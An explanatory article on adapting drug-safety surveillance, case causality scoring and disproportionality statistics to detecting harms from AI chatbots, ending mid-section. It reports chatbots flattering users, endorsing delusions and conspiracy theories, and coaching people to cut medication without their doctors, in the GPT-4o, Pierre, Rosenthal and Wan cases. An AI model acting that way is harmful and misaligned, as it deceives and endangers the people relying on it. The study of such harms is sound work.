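# Public health surveillance and adverse event reporting as a model for detecting harms from AI systems

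## How health agencies find harms after a product is released

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data about illness and injury in a population, including harm from products. After a drug, vaccine or medical device goes on sale, health agencies collect reports of adverse events, look for patterns in them, and check those patterns against medical records. For medicines, this work is called pharmacovigilance. An adverse event is a harmful occurrence after someone uses a product, whether or not the product caused it. A heart attack the day after a flu jab is an adverse event, but it is probably a coincidence. Much of the effort goes into distinguishing coincidences from harm the product caused.

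Researchers and policy advisers have recently proposed monitoring AI systems, especially chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same way. How far that can work depends on how the method works and on conditions that are already met in medicine but easy to overlook, such as a dated record of who received what and a product that stays the same from month to month.

### Why trials miss rare harms

Before a medicine goes on sale, its maker has to test it on people, often only a small number. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the test participants for 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for medicines against rare diseases. Vaccines, which go to healthy people, had a median of 9,772.

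When no one in a trial is harmed, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how large the risk could still be. Suppose everyone who takes a drug has the same chance *p* of some injury. The chance that *n* people all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a trial of 3,000 people, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a trial in which none of 3,000 people was injured is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 1 in 1,000. More generally, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

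For the European medians, the rule gives about 1 in 600 for an ordinary medicine, 1 in 110 for a rare-disease medicine and 1 in 3,300 for a vaccine. If a million people then take the ordinary medicine, an injury that affects 1 in 600 will harm nearly 1,700 of them, even though the trial may have shown no sign of it. Injuries that develop slowly are even harder to detect. Under international guidance, makers of drugs for long-term use should follow at least 100 people for a full year. If none of the 100 has an injury that takes a year to develop, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100. Bouwman and colleagues report that the median number of trial participants for all new medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below 900 from 2017 on.

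If anything, the rule overstates what a trial can rule out. It assumes that investigators would recognise the injury when they saw it, and that the volunteers resemble the patients who will later take the drug, which they often don't. It also applies only when a trial records zero events. Many injuries also occur in people who never used the product, at what epidemiologists call the background rate. A trial may well record a case or two of such an injury, and nobody can say whether the product contributed to them.

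### Thalidomide and the first reporting schemes

Governments learned from thalidomide that they had to keep monitoring drugs for harm after approving them. Doctors in more than 50 countries prescribed it as a sedative and for morning sickness, believing it safer than barbiturates. Babies with malformed limbs were being born in Germany by 1959, but two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and the Australian obstetrician William McBride, linked them to the drug only in 1961, from their own observations. McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies ordinarily had congenital malformations, but that the figure approached 20% among babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018, *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*). His letter already had the essentials: a harm, a background rate to compare it with, and an exposure, meaning contact with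 the suspected cause, including its amount and timing.

By then the drug had harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, about 40% of whom died, according to the 2025 review *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. The United States was spared because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had withheld approval for lack of safety data. Other countries could not rely on a reviewer like Kelsey to block a harmful drug, or on a doctor like McBride to report one in a journal. In 1964 Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for doctors to report suspected side effects. Four years later ten countries began to pool their reports through a World Health Organization (WHO) programme.

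The Yellow Card scheme is still in use and is run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Alison Cave, the agency's chief safety officer, writes in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* that patients have been able to use the scheme since 2005 and that it receives around 60,000 reports in an average year about medicines, vaccines and devices. People can report a harm without being sure that the product caused it. A few reports can be enough to lead to a warning if the injury is unusual. For example, a small number of patients on the blood thinner warfarin developed calciphylaxis, a rare disease with wounds that do not heal, and after a wider search the agency added a warning to the drug's product information.

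In the United States, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) has collected reports on drugs. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collects reports on vaccines. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace FAERS and several other databases and also display VAERS reports. WHO's database, VigiBase, receives reports from more than 160 countries. By the end of 2025, VigiBase held 42.4 million reports, FAERS 26.3 million and VAERS 2.7 million (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*). These totals overlap, since more than half of the reports in FAERS are also in VigiBase.

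All of these systems use passive surveillance, in which the agency waits for patients, clinicians or companies to send reports. The reports it receives therefore depend on who is in the habit of reporting. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding COVID-19 vaccines, consumers supply 53% of the reports in FAERS and 7% of those in Japan's database, where physicians supply 71%. This difference reflects how reporting works in the two countries and has little to do with the drugs. In active surveillance, by contrast, investigators systematically search records or contact people.

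### RotaShield, from first reports to withdrawal

Health agencies find and act on harms in five steps: report, coding, signal, verification and action. The vaccine RotaShield went through all five in about a year. The FDA licensed it on August 31, 1998. It protected infants against rotavirus, a stomach infection that put some 50,000 young American children in hospital each year.

In 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. So did one of 4,633 infants on placebo, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The difference was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the package insert as a possible side effect, and the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines asked for surveillance after release.

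VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after the vaccine between December 1998 and June 2, 1999, and the total reached 15 by early July. In the previous eight years, it had received four such reports for all other vaccines combined.

Coding means turning each account into standard terms, so that a computer can count "bowel folded in on itself" and "intussusception" as the same thing. VigiBase, for example, uses the international dictionaries MedDRA for medical events and WHODrug for medicines, according to its profile paper, *VigiBase* (2026). Because there were only 15 reports, the American staff could also telephone the doctors and parents for details. They found that X-ray or similar imaging had confirmed the diagnosis in every infant. Eight infants had needed surgery, and all of the infants recovered.

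It was less obvious in 1999 than it is now that 15 reports amounted to a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate but short of proof. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a CDC alert dated July 16, 1999, estimated how many cases would occur by coincidence. Before the vaccine existed, hospitals in New York had admitted infants with intussusception at a rate of 51 per 100,000 infant-years (an infant-year is one infant observed for one year). The manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses. That estimate is a denominator, the number of people exposed or the amount of use by which one divides the harms to get a rate. One week of observation after each dose adds up to about 29,000 infant-years, which would include about 15 cases at the New York rate (the agency's range was 14 to 16). VAERS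 held 11 reports of illness within a week of a dose among infants vaccinated in the period the estimate covered.

The raw count alone gave no sign of a problem, but two other things alarmed the agency. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, most of them after their first, whereas coincidental cases would have been spread over the following weeks and months. It was also well known that many cases are never reported to VAERS, so 11 reports where 15 cases were expected could mean that many more than 15 cases had occurred. Later work suggested that VAERS had missed about half of the cases.

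Investigators had begun checking the signal before it was public. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) dates the start of the investigation to May 27, 1999, when VAERS had nine reports. The quickest evidence came from existing active surveillance. Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organisation, was monitoring the vaccine in a study that the manufacturer had to fund as a condition of the licence, and its staff could search discharge diagnoses and imaging records for every enrolled infant. They found intussusception at a rate of 314 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose, against 45 among unvaccinated infants. This result was inconclusive because the higher rate was based on a single baby, and the confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.7 to 50.

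Minnesota's health department also looked for cases of intussusception. Its case definition, the fixed criteria for what counts as a case, covered infants between 30 days and 11 months old who were hospitalized with the condition. Imaging or surgery had to have confirmed the diagnosis, and the illness had to have begun between November 1998 and June 1999. Eighteen infants met the criteria, and five of them had received the vaccine. The rate in the week after a dose was 292 per 100,000 infant-years, close to Kaiser's figure.

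The CDC acknowledged that none of this was proof. On July 16 it nevertheless recommended suspending the vaccine, because three weak sources agreed and waiting would do little harm. Better data would arrive within months, and in most of the country the rotavirus season was still four to six months away.

CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a retrospective account from 2004, gives the results of the two studies that confirmed the vaccine raised the risk of intussusception. Murphy and colleagues compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who did not, across 19 states, and found a 37-fold increase in risk three to seven days after the first dose (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 110.1). The other study used the records of 463,277 children in managed care organisations, of whom 56,253 had received the vaccine, and found a 30-fold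 increase over the same days (8.8 to 104.9). The extra risk was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 11,000 vaccinated infants. In October 1999 the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield and the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation.

At that level of risk, the 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials would have included one or two extra cases, too few for any statistical test to detect. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants. The Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's programme for searching health records, describes this as enough to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's.

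Whether the vaccine's risk was acceptable depended on how well a country could treat rotavirus. American doctors could prevent most of the severe complications with oral rehydration, which made one or two bowel obstructions per 10,000 infants seem too high a risk for the benefit. Worldwide, rotavirus was killing an estimated 600,000 small children a year, and the same risk might have been acceptable in a country with few clinics.

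### What a count of reports can mean

VAERS held 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield in early July 1999. By the end of December, it held 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August, and reviewers confirmed 95 of those from medical records. Vaccination had nearly stopped in July. Reports rose because doctors and parents had heard about the problem and reported cases they had let pass before, not because the vaccine had become more dangerous.

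A simple identity shows why this can happen with any product:

reports = people exposed × harm rate × chance that someone reports the harm

The agency sees only the left-hand side. Under-reporting, the failure of most harms to reach a reporting system, makes the last term small, and it would be tolerable if the term were at least constant. An invented example, with a chatbot in place of a vaccine, shows what goes wrong when it moves:

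| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harms per 100,000 users | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance that someone reports a harm | 5% | 10% |
| Reports | 50 | 150 |

Reports have tripled while the risk to each user has halved. The number of injured people has risen by half, so the company that says its product is safer and the critic who says more people are being hurt are both right. The same 150 reports would have come in if only the number of users had tripled, or if only the risk had tripled among the original 100 million users. To choose between these explanations, an agency needs the number of users and some idea of how reporting has changed, and the reports contain neither.

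The harm rate in the identity also has two parts, the injuries the product causes and those that would have happened anyway, because people report adverse events whatever their cause. Intussusception is rare enough that a cluster of a dozen cases stands out. But if an injury affects 10 in every 100,000 people a year regardless of chatbot use, 300 million users would have 30,000 cases a year even if the chatbot caused none. The 1,500 injuries in the second column would have to be detected on top of those.

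### The difficulty with AI

Every term in the identity is harder to determine for a chatbot than it was for RotaShield. An infant got the vaccine from a clinician, on a known date, in at most three doses. People use chatbots at home and at work, for two minutes or six hours, and often use several. Doctors' notes seldom mention this use. Only the companies' logs contain a full record of exposure. In one way those logs are better than anything medicine has, since they can show minute by minute what passed between the product and the patient, but outsiders ordinarily cannot consult them.

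AI products also change after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and the company reversed the change about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe the episode in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. The withdrawal was much faster than RotaShield's and happened without any formal reporting system, but the fault was obvious and widespread. If it had injured one user in 50,000, and the injuries had taken months to appear, the version responsible would have been gone before anyone wrote up the first case.

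RotaShield was close to an ideal case for this kind of surveillance. The CDC's retrospective attributes the success to an unusual injury that followed soon after the dose, at a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, and cautions that disorders with a delayed or gradual onset are harder to detect. Many of the harms people fear from chatbots, such as emotional dependence or worsening depression, develop gradually and are also common among people who have never used one.

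Existing schemes cover only a small part of the problem. The Yellow Card accepts reports about medical devices, which include software, apps and artificial intelligence according to NHS Scotland's *Yellow Card Scheme* (2026), but a general-purpose chatbot is not ordinarily a medical device. In *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho therefore call for adverse event reporting designed for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) urges the state's government to adopt such reporting. The main doubt, which supporters share, is how much these reports could establish. Dai and colleagues, who count VAERS among their models, point out that social media posts pick up the failures most likely to go viral, and that without data on actual use,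 nobody can determine from posts what caused a failure or how often it occurs.

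## Case reports and judging the cause of a single injury

Every report to a surveillance system begins as an account of one person's injury. It is hard to establish whether a product caused the injury because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared without the product. Pharmacovigilance staff therefore use a short list of questions to judge how likely it is that the product was the cause, a procedure they call causality assessment. Most of these questions also make sense for chatbots. A few have no good answer when applied to chatbots, but a chatbot can leave a kind of evidence that no drug does.

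### How assessors judge a case

Assessors first ask whether the illness began after the person took the product, and after a plausible interval. They look for other causes, such as an existing disease or a second drug. Then they ask about dechallenge, which means stopping the product to see whether the illness improves, and rechallenge, which means resuming it to see whether the illness returns. Suppose a patient gets a rash two days after starting an antibiotic, the rash clears after they stop, and it returns a year later when another doctor prescribes the same drug. If the drug wasn't the cause, the rash would have had to follow it by chance twice. Doctors rarely rechallenge on purpose after a serious injury, so most rechallenges are accidents like this one. Neither test is possible when the patient has died.

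The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which manages VigiBase for the WHO, sorts the answers into six categories:

| WHO-UMC category | What the assessor must find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug explains the event; it improves on stopping; it is a specific, recognised disorder; it returns on rechallenge, if a rechallenge is needed |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; it improves on stopping; no rechallenge needed |
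| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could also explain the event; what happened on stopping may be unclear |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | More data are needed, or are on their way |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it |

The main alternative is a score that the pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. It has ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points. A total of 9 or more makes a drug reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Naranjo's group had six doctors and pharmacists judge 63 suspected reactions, first using their own judgment and later using the score. Pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of the cases without the score and on 83% to 92% with it. The score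 made their judgments more consistent, but those judgments could still be wrong, because all six assessors would miss anything important that the ten questions leave out.

Case reports can justify further investigation even when they can't establish what caused an injury. A committee of the French medicines agency, ANSM (2026), considered seven European reports of aggression in patients taking Erleada, a prostate cancer drug. It could not establish that the drug was responsible, because the reports either left room for other causes or lacked documentation. But the timing was consistent with an effect of the drug, there was no psychiatric history, animal data existed, and the product information for similar drugs already mentioned anxiety or depression. The committee voted unanimously to examine psychiatric effects in the drug's next periodic safety review.

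### A case of delusions after heavy chatbot use

Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases of people who developed delusions during long, intense use of a chatbot. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. The published accounts describe delusions far more often than the hallucinations or disordered thinking common in other psychoses.

In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and three colleagues described one of the best documented cases, that of a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The doctors read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital on an antipsychotic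 drug. Her delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and kept using chatbots intensively.

The Naranjo score was not designed for chatbot cases, but its questions help show where the evidence is strong and where it is missing. The table scores the case twice. The strict column gives points only where the chatbot's effect can be distinguished from the effects of other changes, and the generous column drops that requirement. A question that can't be answered scores 0 in both columns.

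| Naranjo question | Yes / no | The woman's case | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | No, only suggestive ones | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 / −1 | Yes, the delusion emerged with heavy use | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping, or after a specific antidote? | +1 / 0 | It improved in hospital, on an antipsychotic | 0 | +1 |
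| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 / −1 | It returned, but her medication had changed too | 0 | +2 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 / +2 | Yes, the stimulant and lack of sleep | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return when the patient got a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Nobody tried | 0 | 0 |
| Did blood tests find a toxic concentration? | +1 / 0 | A chatbot has no equivalent | 0 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 / 0 | Unknown, though logs could help | 0 | 0 |
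| Had an earlier exposure caused a similar reaction? | +1 / 0 | No known earlier episode | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | Yes, clinicians observed the psychosis | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **2** | **5** |

The chatbot is a possible cause on the strict total and a probable one on the generous total, and the whole difference comes from dechallenge and rechallenge. Everything changed together, which weakens what looks like the best evidence in the case. An antipsychotic relieves delusions whatever their cause, so it is not a specific antidote to chatbots. Her recovery would be much stronger evidence if she had stopped using the chatbot but kept taking the stimulant. Under the WHO-UMC criteria the case is "possible", since the stimulant and the lack of sleep could explain it without the chatbot.

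Both systems also treat other causes as alternatives to the product. But psychiatrists who write about these cases mostly suspect that chatbots act on people who are already vulnerable because of sleeplessness, isolation, drugs or an earlier illness. If that is right, the stimulant, the lost sleep and the chatbot may have harmed the woman only in combination, and the score takes off a point for something that was part of the mechanism. An assessor can record contributing causes separately from alternative ones, though this makes the scale less tidy.

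### What a transcript adds

A pill bottle shows the drug, the strength and the date a pharmacist dispensed it, but not whether the patient swallowed the pills. A saved transcript records the exposure itself, including every word, the number of messages the user sent and often the time of each one. In the woman's case, it let her doctors see a plausible mechanism in the conversation. A chatbot can strengthen a false belief by endorsing it, and Myra Cheng and colleagues have found that popular models affirm their users about 50% more than other people do.

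A pill bottle is in some ways better evidence than a chatbot transcript. A laboratory can test the leftover pills, and thousands of other patients have taken identical ones. A chatbot composes each answer for one user, may answer the same question differently a minute later, and may run on a model since withdrawn. People also delete conversations, use several chatbots, or hand over only the parts that seem relevant. To judge a transcript properly, an investigator would need the complete log, the model's version, and any stored information about the user that shaped the replies.

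Without a transcript, investigators may be unable to establish what an AI system told an injured person. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations, and his blood bromide was more than 200 times the upper normal level. That result meets the Naranjo criterion for toxic concentration, and few other causes could explain it. But the doctors did not have his conversations. They asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question and got an answer that mentioned bromide, which makes his account credible but does not show what he had read.

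### Which came first

People who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots because of the illness. Someone at the start of a manic episode sleeps little, talks a great deal and takes up grand projects, and a chatbot is available at four in the morning when friends are not. Heavy use would then be an early symptom. This is reverse causation, a familiar problem in drug research. For example, patients take painkillers for the first aches of an undiagnosed cancer, so the painkillers seem to precede the cancer and can look like its cause.

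A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a chatbot's advice caused an injury when the person may already have been ill. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He says that it helped him choose medications, told him how to dose them and reassured him when he went against his doctor. But he was asking about treatment for mental health struggles, which suggests that at least some of them came before the advice. Even if these allegations are all true, the crisis might have happened without the advice. Or he may have been mildly unwell, and the advice made him much worse.

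Dated transcripts can help an investigator judge the cause. The investigator can find where the strange idea first appears and check whether the user or the chatbot introduced it. If a man's opening message already contains a complete delusion, the chatbot did not start it, though it may have strengthened it. In one widely reported case, the delusion seems to have begun during the conversations. A man with no psychiatric diagnosis started using ChatGPT for his son's school assignment, and within three weeks he was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Message times also give a rough record of sleep, so an investigator can check whether the sleepless nights began before or after the long conversations.

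Chat logs do not record what happens away from the screen. A first psychosis often follows months of withdrawal and suspicion that relatives recognise only later, and a chat history may begin partway through those months. Investigators therefore also need relatives' accounts, medical notes and prescription records. Causation can also run in both directions in the same person, when early symptoms lead to heavier chatbot use, which then worsens the symptoms.

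### Injuries from following advice

The cause is usually easier to judge when someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice and is injured. Investigators have to judge whether the drug or action caused the injury, which they can often determine from ordinary pharmacology, and whether the person would have done the same thing without the chatbot.

France's medicines agency, the ANSM, warned the public about such cases in November 2026, in an alert headed *Médicaments et traitements*. It had received eight reports of medication incidents after someone used an AI tool between 2024 and 2026, and one of the patients needed hospital treatment, according to What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026). Most of the harm came from dosing errors, according to *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses* (Claereboudt, 2026). *Automédication par l'intelligence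 artificielle* (Chauvin, 2026) describes paracetamol overdoses, which damage the liver. It also describes a pregnant woman who was poisoned by a dose of a migraine drug that a chatbot had recommended, and someone who received the wrong product because of a faulty automatic translation of a prescription.

These reports could reach a drug agency because France's definition of an adverse drug reaction includes harm from overdoses and medication errors (Veyrac, 2026, *Iatrogénie médicamenteuse*, a university course on harm from medicines). The suspected product on the form is therefore the paracetamol, and the chatbot appears only as a circumstance, if the patient mentions it and the clinician writes it down. Delusions that grow out of a conversation with a chatbot would not be reported this way at all, because they involve no medicine.

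Doctors can often be nearly certain that a paracetamol overdose caused a patient's liver injury, because they can measure the drug in the blood and know what an overdose does to the liver. A pharmacist can compare the dose the chatbot recommended with the leaflet in the box. Judging whether the chatbot's advice led to the overdose depends on the transcript and the patient's habits, since a person who has exceeded the dose before may have been looking for permission to do it again.

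French reports arrive through regional pharmacovigilance centres, and staff at five of them, in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne, had already written about the problem. *When generative AI goes off the rails* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026), published online in August, deals with adverse drug reactions linked to generative AI. Its patients may include some of the agency's eight, so combining the two sources could count the same person twice.

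According to Chauvin, the pharmacovigilance centres fear that there are many more cases than the eight reported. The article also cites OpenAI's figure of more than 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Dividing the eight reports by that figure would give a meaningless rate, because the reports come from one country and the users from all over the world.

### The death of Bowen Wan

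Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle who had had epilepsy since her youth, died of a seizure at 31. Her family sued OpenAI on October 27, 2026. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) summarises the complaint and the *New York Times* reporting on it. Wan began using ChatGPT in 2023, and by 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it. She used it to draft messages asking her doctor for a lower dose of an antidepressant. When she asked whether the two of them could cut the pills without telling the doctor, it enthusiastically agreed. It called this "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard. The family alleges that ChatGPT also coached her on lowering the dose of her epilepsy medication, and that she died as a result.

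These claims come from one side, whose lawyers chose which passages to quote in the complaint. If the quotations are accurate, they establish that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, but not that the advice killed her. Lowering the dose of an epilepsy drug is a well-known cause of seizures, so the mechanism is sound. But Wan's medication had become less effective around 2021, two years before she first used ChatGPT, and she was already having seizures almost daily. Poorly controlled epilepsy can itself be fatal. Because she died, it is impossible to do a dechallenge, which means withdrawing the suspected cause to see whether the harm stops.

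An assessor would want to know how much medicine she was taking when she died. Pharmacy records and blood tests after death can help establish this. The complete transcript would show when the chatbot suggested each reduction and whether she followed it. The family's case would be much stronger if her seizures became more frequent or more severe after each cut, because that would be a dose-response relationship within one patient. A court can order a company to hand over such transcripts, but a doctor writing a case report cannot.

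### Delay, and the need for separate case definitions

A chatbot can also do harm by keeping someone away from a doctor. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, cites a test of four major chatbots in which some answers left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage. Others suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. The test found faulty answers but did not follow anyone who relied on them. If someone having a heart attack delays care because of such an answer, the hospital will record a heart attack in a patient who came in late, and staff are unlikely to suspect a chatbot unless the patient mentions it.

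Harm from delayed treatment is also the hardest kind to attribute. The disease causes the injury, and the chatbot's contribution is only the difference between the actual outcome and the likely outcome with earlier treatment. To estimate that difference, an assessor has to guess when the person would have gone to hospital without the chatbot. The chatbot may have led some people to go sooner than they otherwise would have.

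One case definition was enough for RotaShield, because investigators were looking for a single injury. For chatbots, one definition would mix together events that need different evidence. Workable definitions might look like this:

| Route to harm | What must have happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | A clinician finds new or worse delusions, mania or suicidal behaviour, and related themes appear in conversations from before the onset or worsening | Complete transcript, psychiatric notes, history of sleep and drug use |
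| Bad advice acted on | The chatbot gave advice that conflicts with product information or standard care, the person followed it, and the injury is one that the action can cause | Transcript, pharmacy records, blood tests |
| Delay in seeking care | The person described symptoms that call for prompt care, the chatbot reassured them or left out the warning, and they sought care later than guidelines recommend | Times of symptoms, messages and arrival at hospital |

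Such definitions would specify what counts as a case but wouldn't establish its cause. Many vaccine definitions also have levels of certainty, and these could too. A case with a complete transcript and medical records would rank above one based on a relative's memory. Some cases fit two rows. Rosenthal's allegations involve both advice about drugs and a mental health crisis, so investigators would have to decide in advance whether to count him once or twice.

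### How cases reach a collection

In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter points out that no rule like those for medicines requires anyone to report harm from a chatbot. Volunteers and researchers have collected cases themselves. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or their relatives, publishes stories submitted by the public or reported in the media. Reiter finds the stories moving but does not know whether they are representative. He also notes that most people have never heard of the project, so they would not think to write to it.

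In 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm. Many came from a support group, and others had already appeared in news stories. With the logs, the researchers could study how users and chatbots behaved throughout a long delusional conversation, which they could not have learned from a short testimonial. But the study included only people who reported harm, had kept their logs and were willing to share them. Even if the chatbots flattered these users constantly, they may have flattered unharmed users just as much, so the study cannot show that flattery caused the harm.

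Lawsuits are bound to overrepresent deaths and hospital stays, because they require an injury grave enough to justify the cost, a living plaintiff and usually a transcript with damaging passages. Medical journals prefer cases that are new and strange. Reiter thinks the most representative data would come from health providers, and cites a Danish search of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients harmed by chatbot use.

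None of these filters would matter much if the only question were whether a chatbot can ever contribute to an injury. One well-documented case may be enough for that, and a handful of similar ones is a good reason to look for more. Frequency is another matter, and a table with four cells shows why:

| | Became ill | Did not become ill |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot use | *a* | *b* |
| Little or no use | *c* | *d* |

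The relative risk is the risk among heavy users, *a*/(*a* + *b*), divided by the risk among everyone else, *c*/(*c* + *d*). Case collections contain an unknown part of *a* and nothing from the other three cells. Even if investigators found every case, and 1,000 of a million heavy users had become ill, the case reports alone could not show whether heavy users were at greater risk. Their risk would be the same as everyone else's if 1 in 1,000 other people also became ill, but five times as high if only 1 in 5,000 did.

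Even a relative risk of five could reflect reverse causation if people who were already falling ill had become heavy chatbot users. The average effect of chatbots on health also depends on the people they help. Someone whom a chatbot persuaded to call an ambulance in time has no injury to report to the Human Line Project.

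## Finding statistical signals in voluntary reports

Case reports fill part of one cell in the table of users and illnesses, the cell for people who used the product and became ill. A voluntary reporting system cannot fill the other three, because people do not write in to say that they used a product and stayed well. But an agency with thousands of reports about many products can build a different table from the reports alone, and check whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Statisticians call such an excess disproportionality. Drug safety organisations began to screen their databases for it routinely in the late 1990s. Screening is necessary because nobody can read the 42 million reports in VigiBase and notice which pairs of product and harm keep recurring.

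### A table made of reports

Raw counts of reports depend heavily on how many people use a product. The veterinary commentary *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)* notes that in 2024 there were 727 reports of adverse reactions to paracetamol and 10 to meloxicam, another painkiller, probably because far more people take paracetamol.

Suppose a reporting system for AI products holds 30,400 reports, 400 of them about chatbot X, and an analyst wants to know whether X is linked to a harm such as new delusions.

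| | Reports naming the harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | *a* = 12 | *b* = 388 | 400 |
| All other products | *c* = 150 | *d* = 29,850 | 30,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of X's reports by its share of everyone else's:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 0.03 ÷ 0.005 = 6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

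ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = (12/388) ÷ (150/29,850) ≈ 6.2

The two are close when the harm is a small part of all reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR is calculated as ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), then converted back from the log scale, and here runs from 3.4 to 11.2. Nearly all of that width is due to 1/*a*. Another dozen reports that mention both X and the harm would narrow the interval, while another 30,000 about other products would barely change it.

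These ratios are attractive because they need no count of users. If X had ten times as many users, and nothing else changed, both the 12 and the 388 would grow tenfold and the share would stay at 3%. A general reluctance to report problems with X would also leave the share unchanged, because it would reduce both numbers by the same proportion.

The PRR still depends on what else people report about X. Suppose the company fixes a billing fault that had caused 200 complaints. The harm now accounts for 12 of X's 200 reports, or 6%, and the PRR doubles to 12, although the chatbot is as likely to harm a user as before. A PRR of 6 therefore means that this harm made up six times the usual share of complaints about X, not that users of X have six times the risk.

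### Shrinking small counts

If chatbot Y has only two reports in the database and one mentions the harm, its PRR is 0.5 ÷ 0.005 = 100, based on a single report. A large database contains many such chatbot-harm pairs, so ranking them by PRR alone would put flukes at the top.

Bayesian methods deal with this by pulling ratios based on few reports towards 1. One of them is the information component (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses. The analyst first works out how many reports of the harm X would have if products and harms were unrelated. That is X's reports times the harm's reports, divided by all reports: 400 × 162 ÷ 30,400, or about 2.1. The plain IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, so 0 means no excess and each extra point means a doubling. The shrunken version, as *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, gives it, adds half a report to each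 side:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

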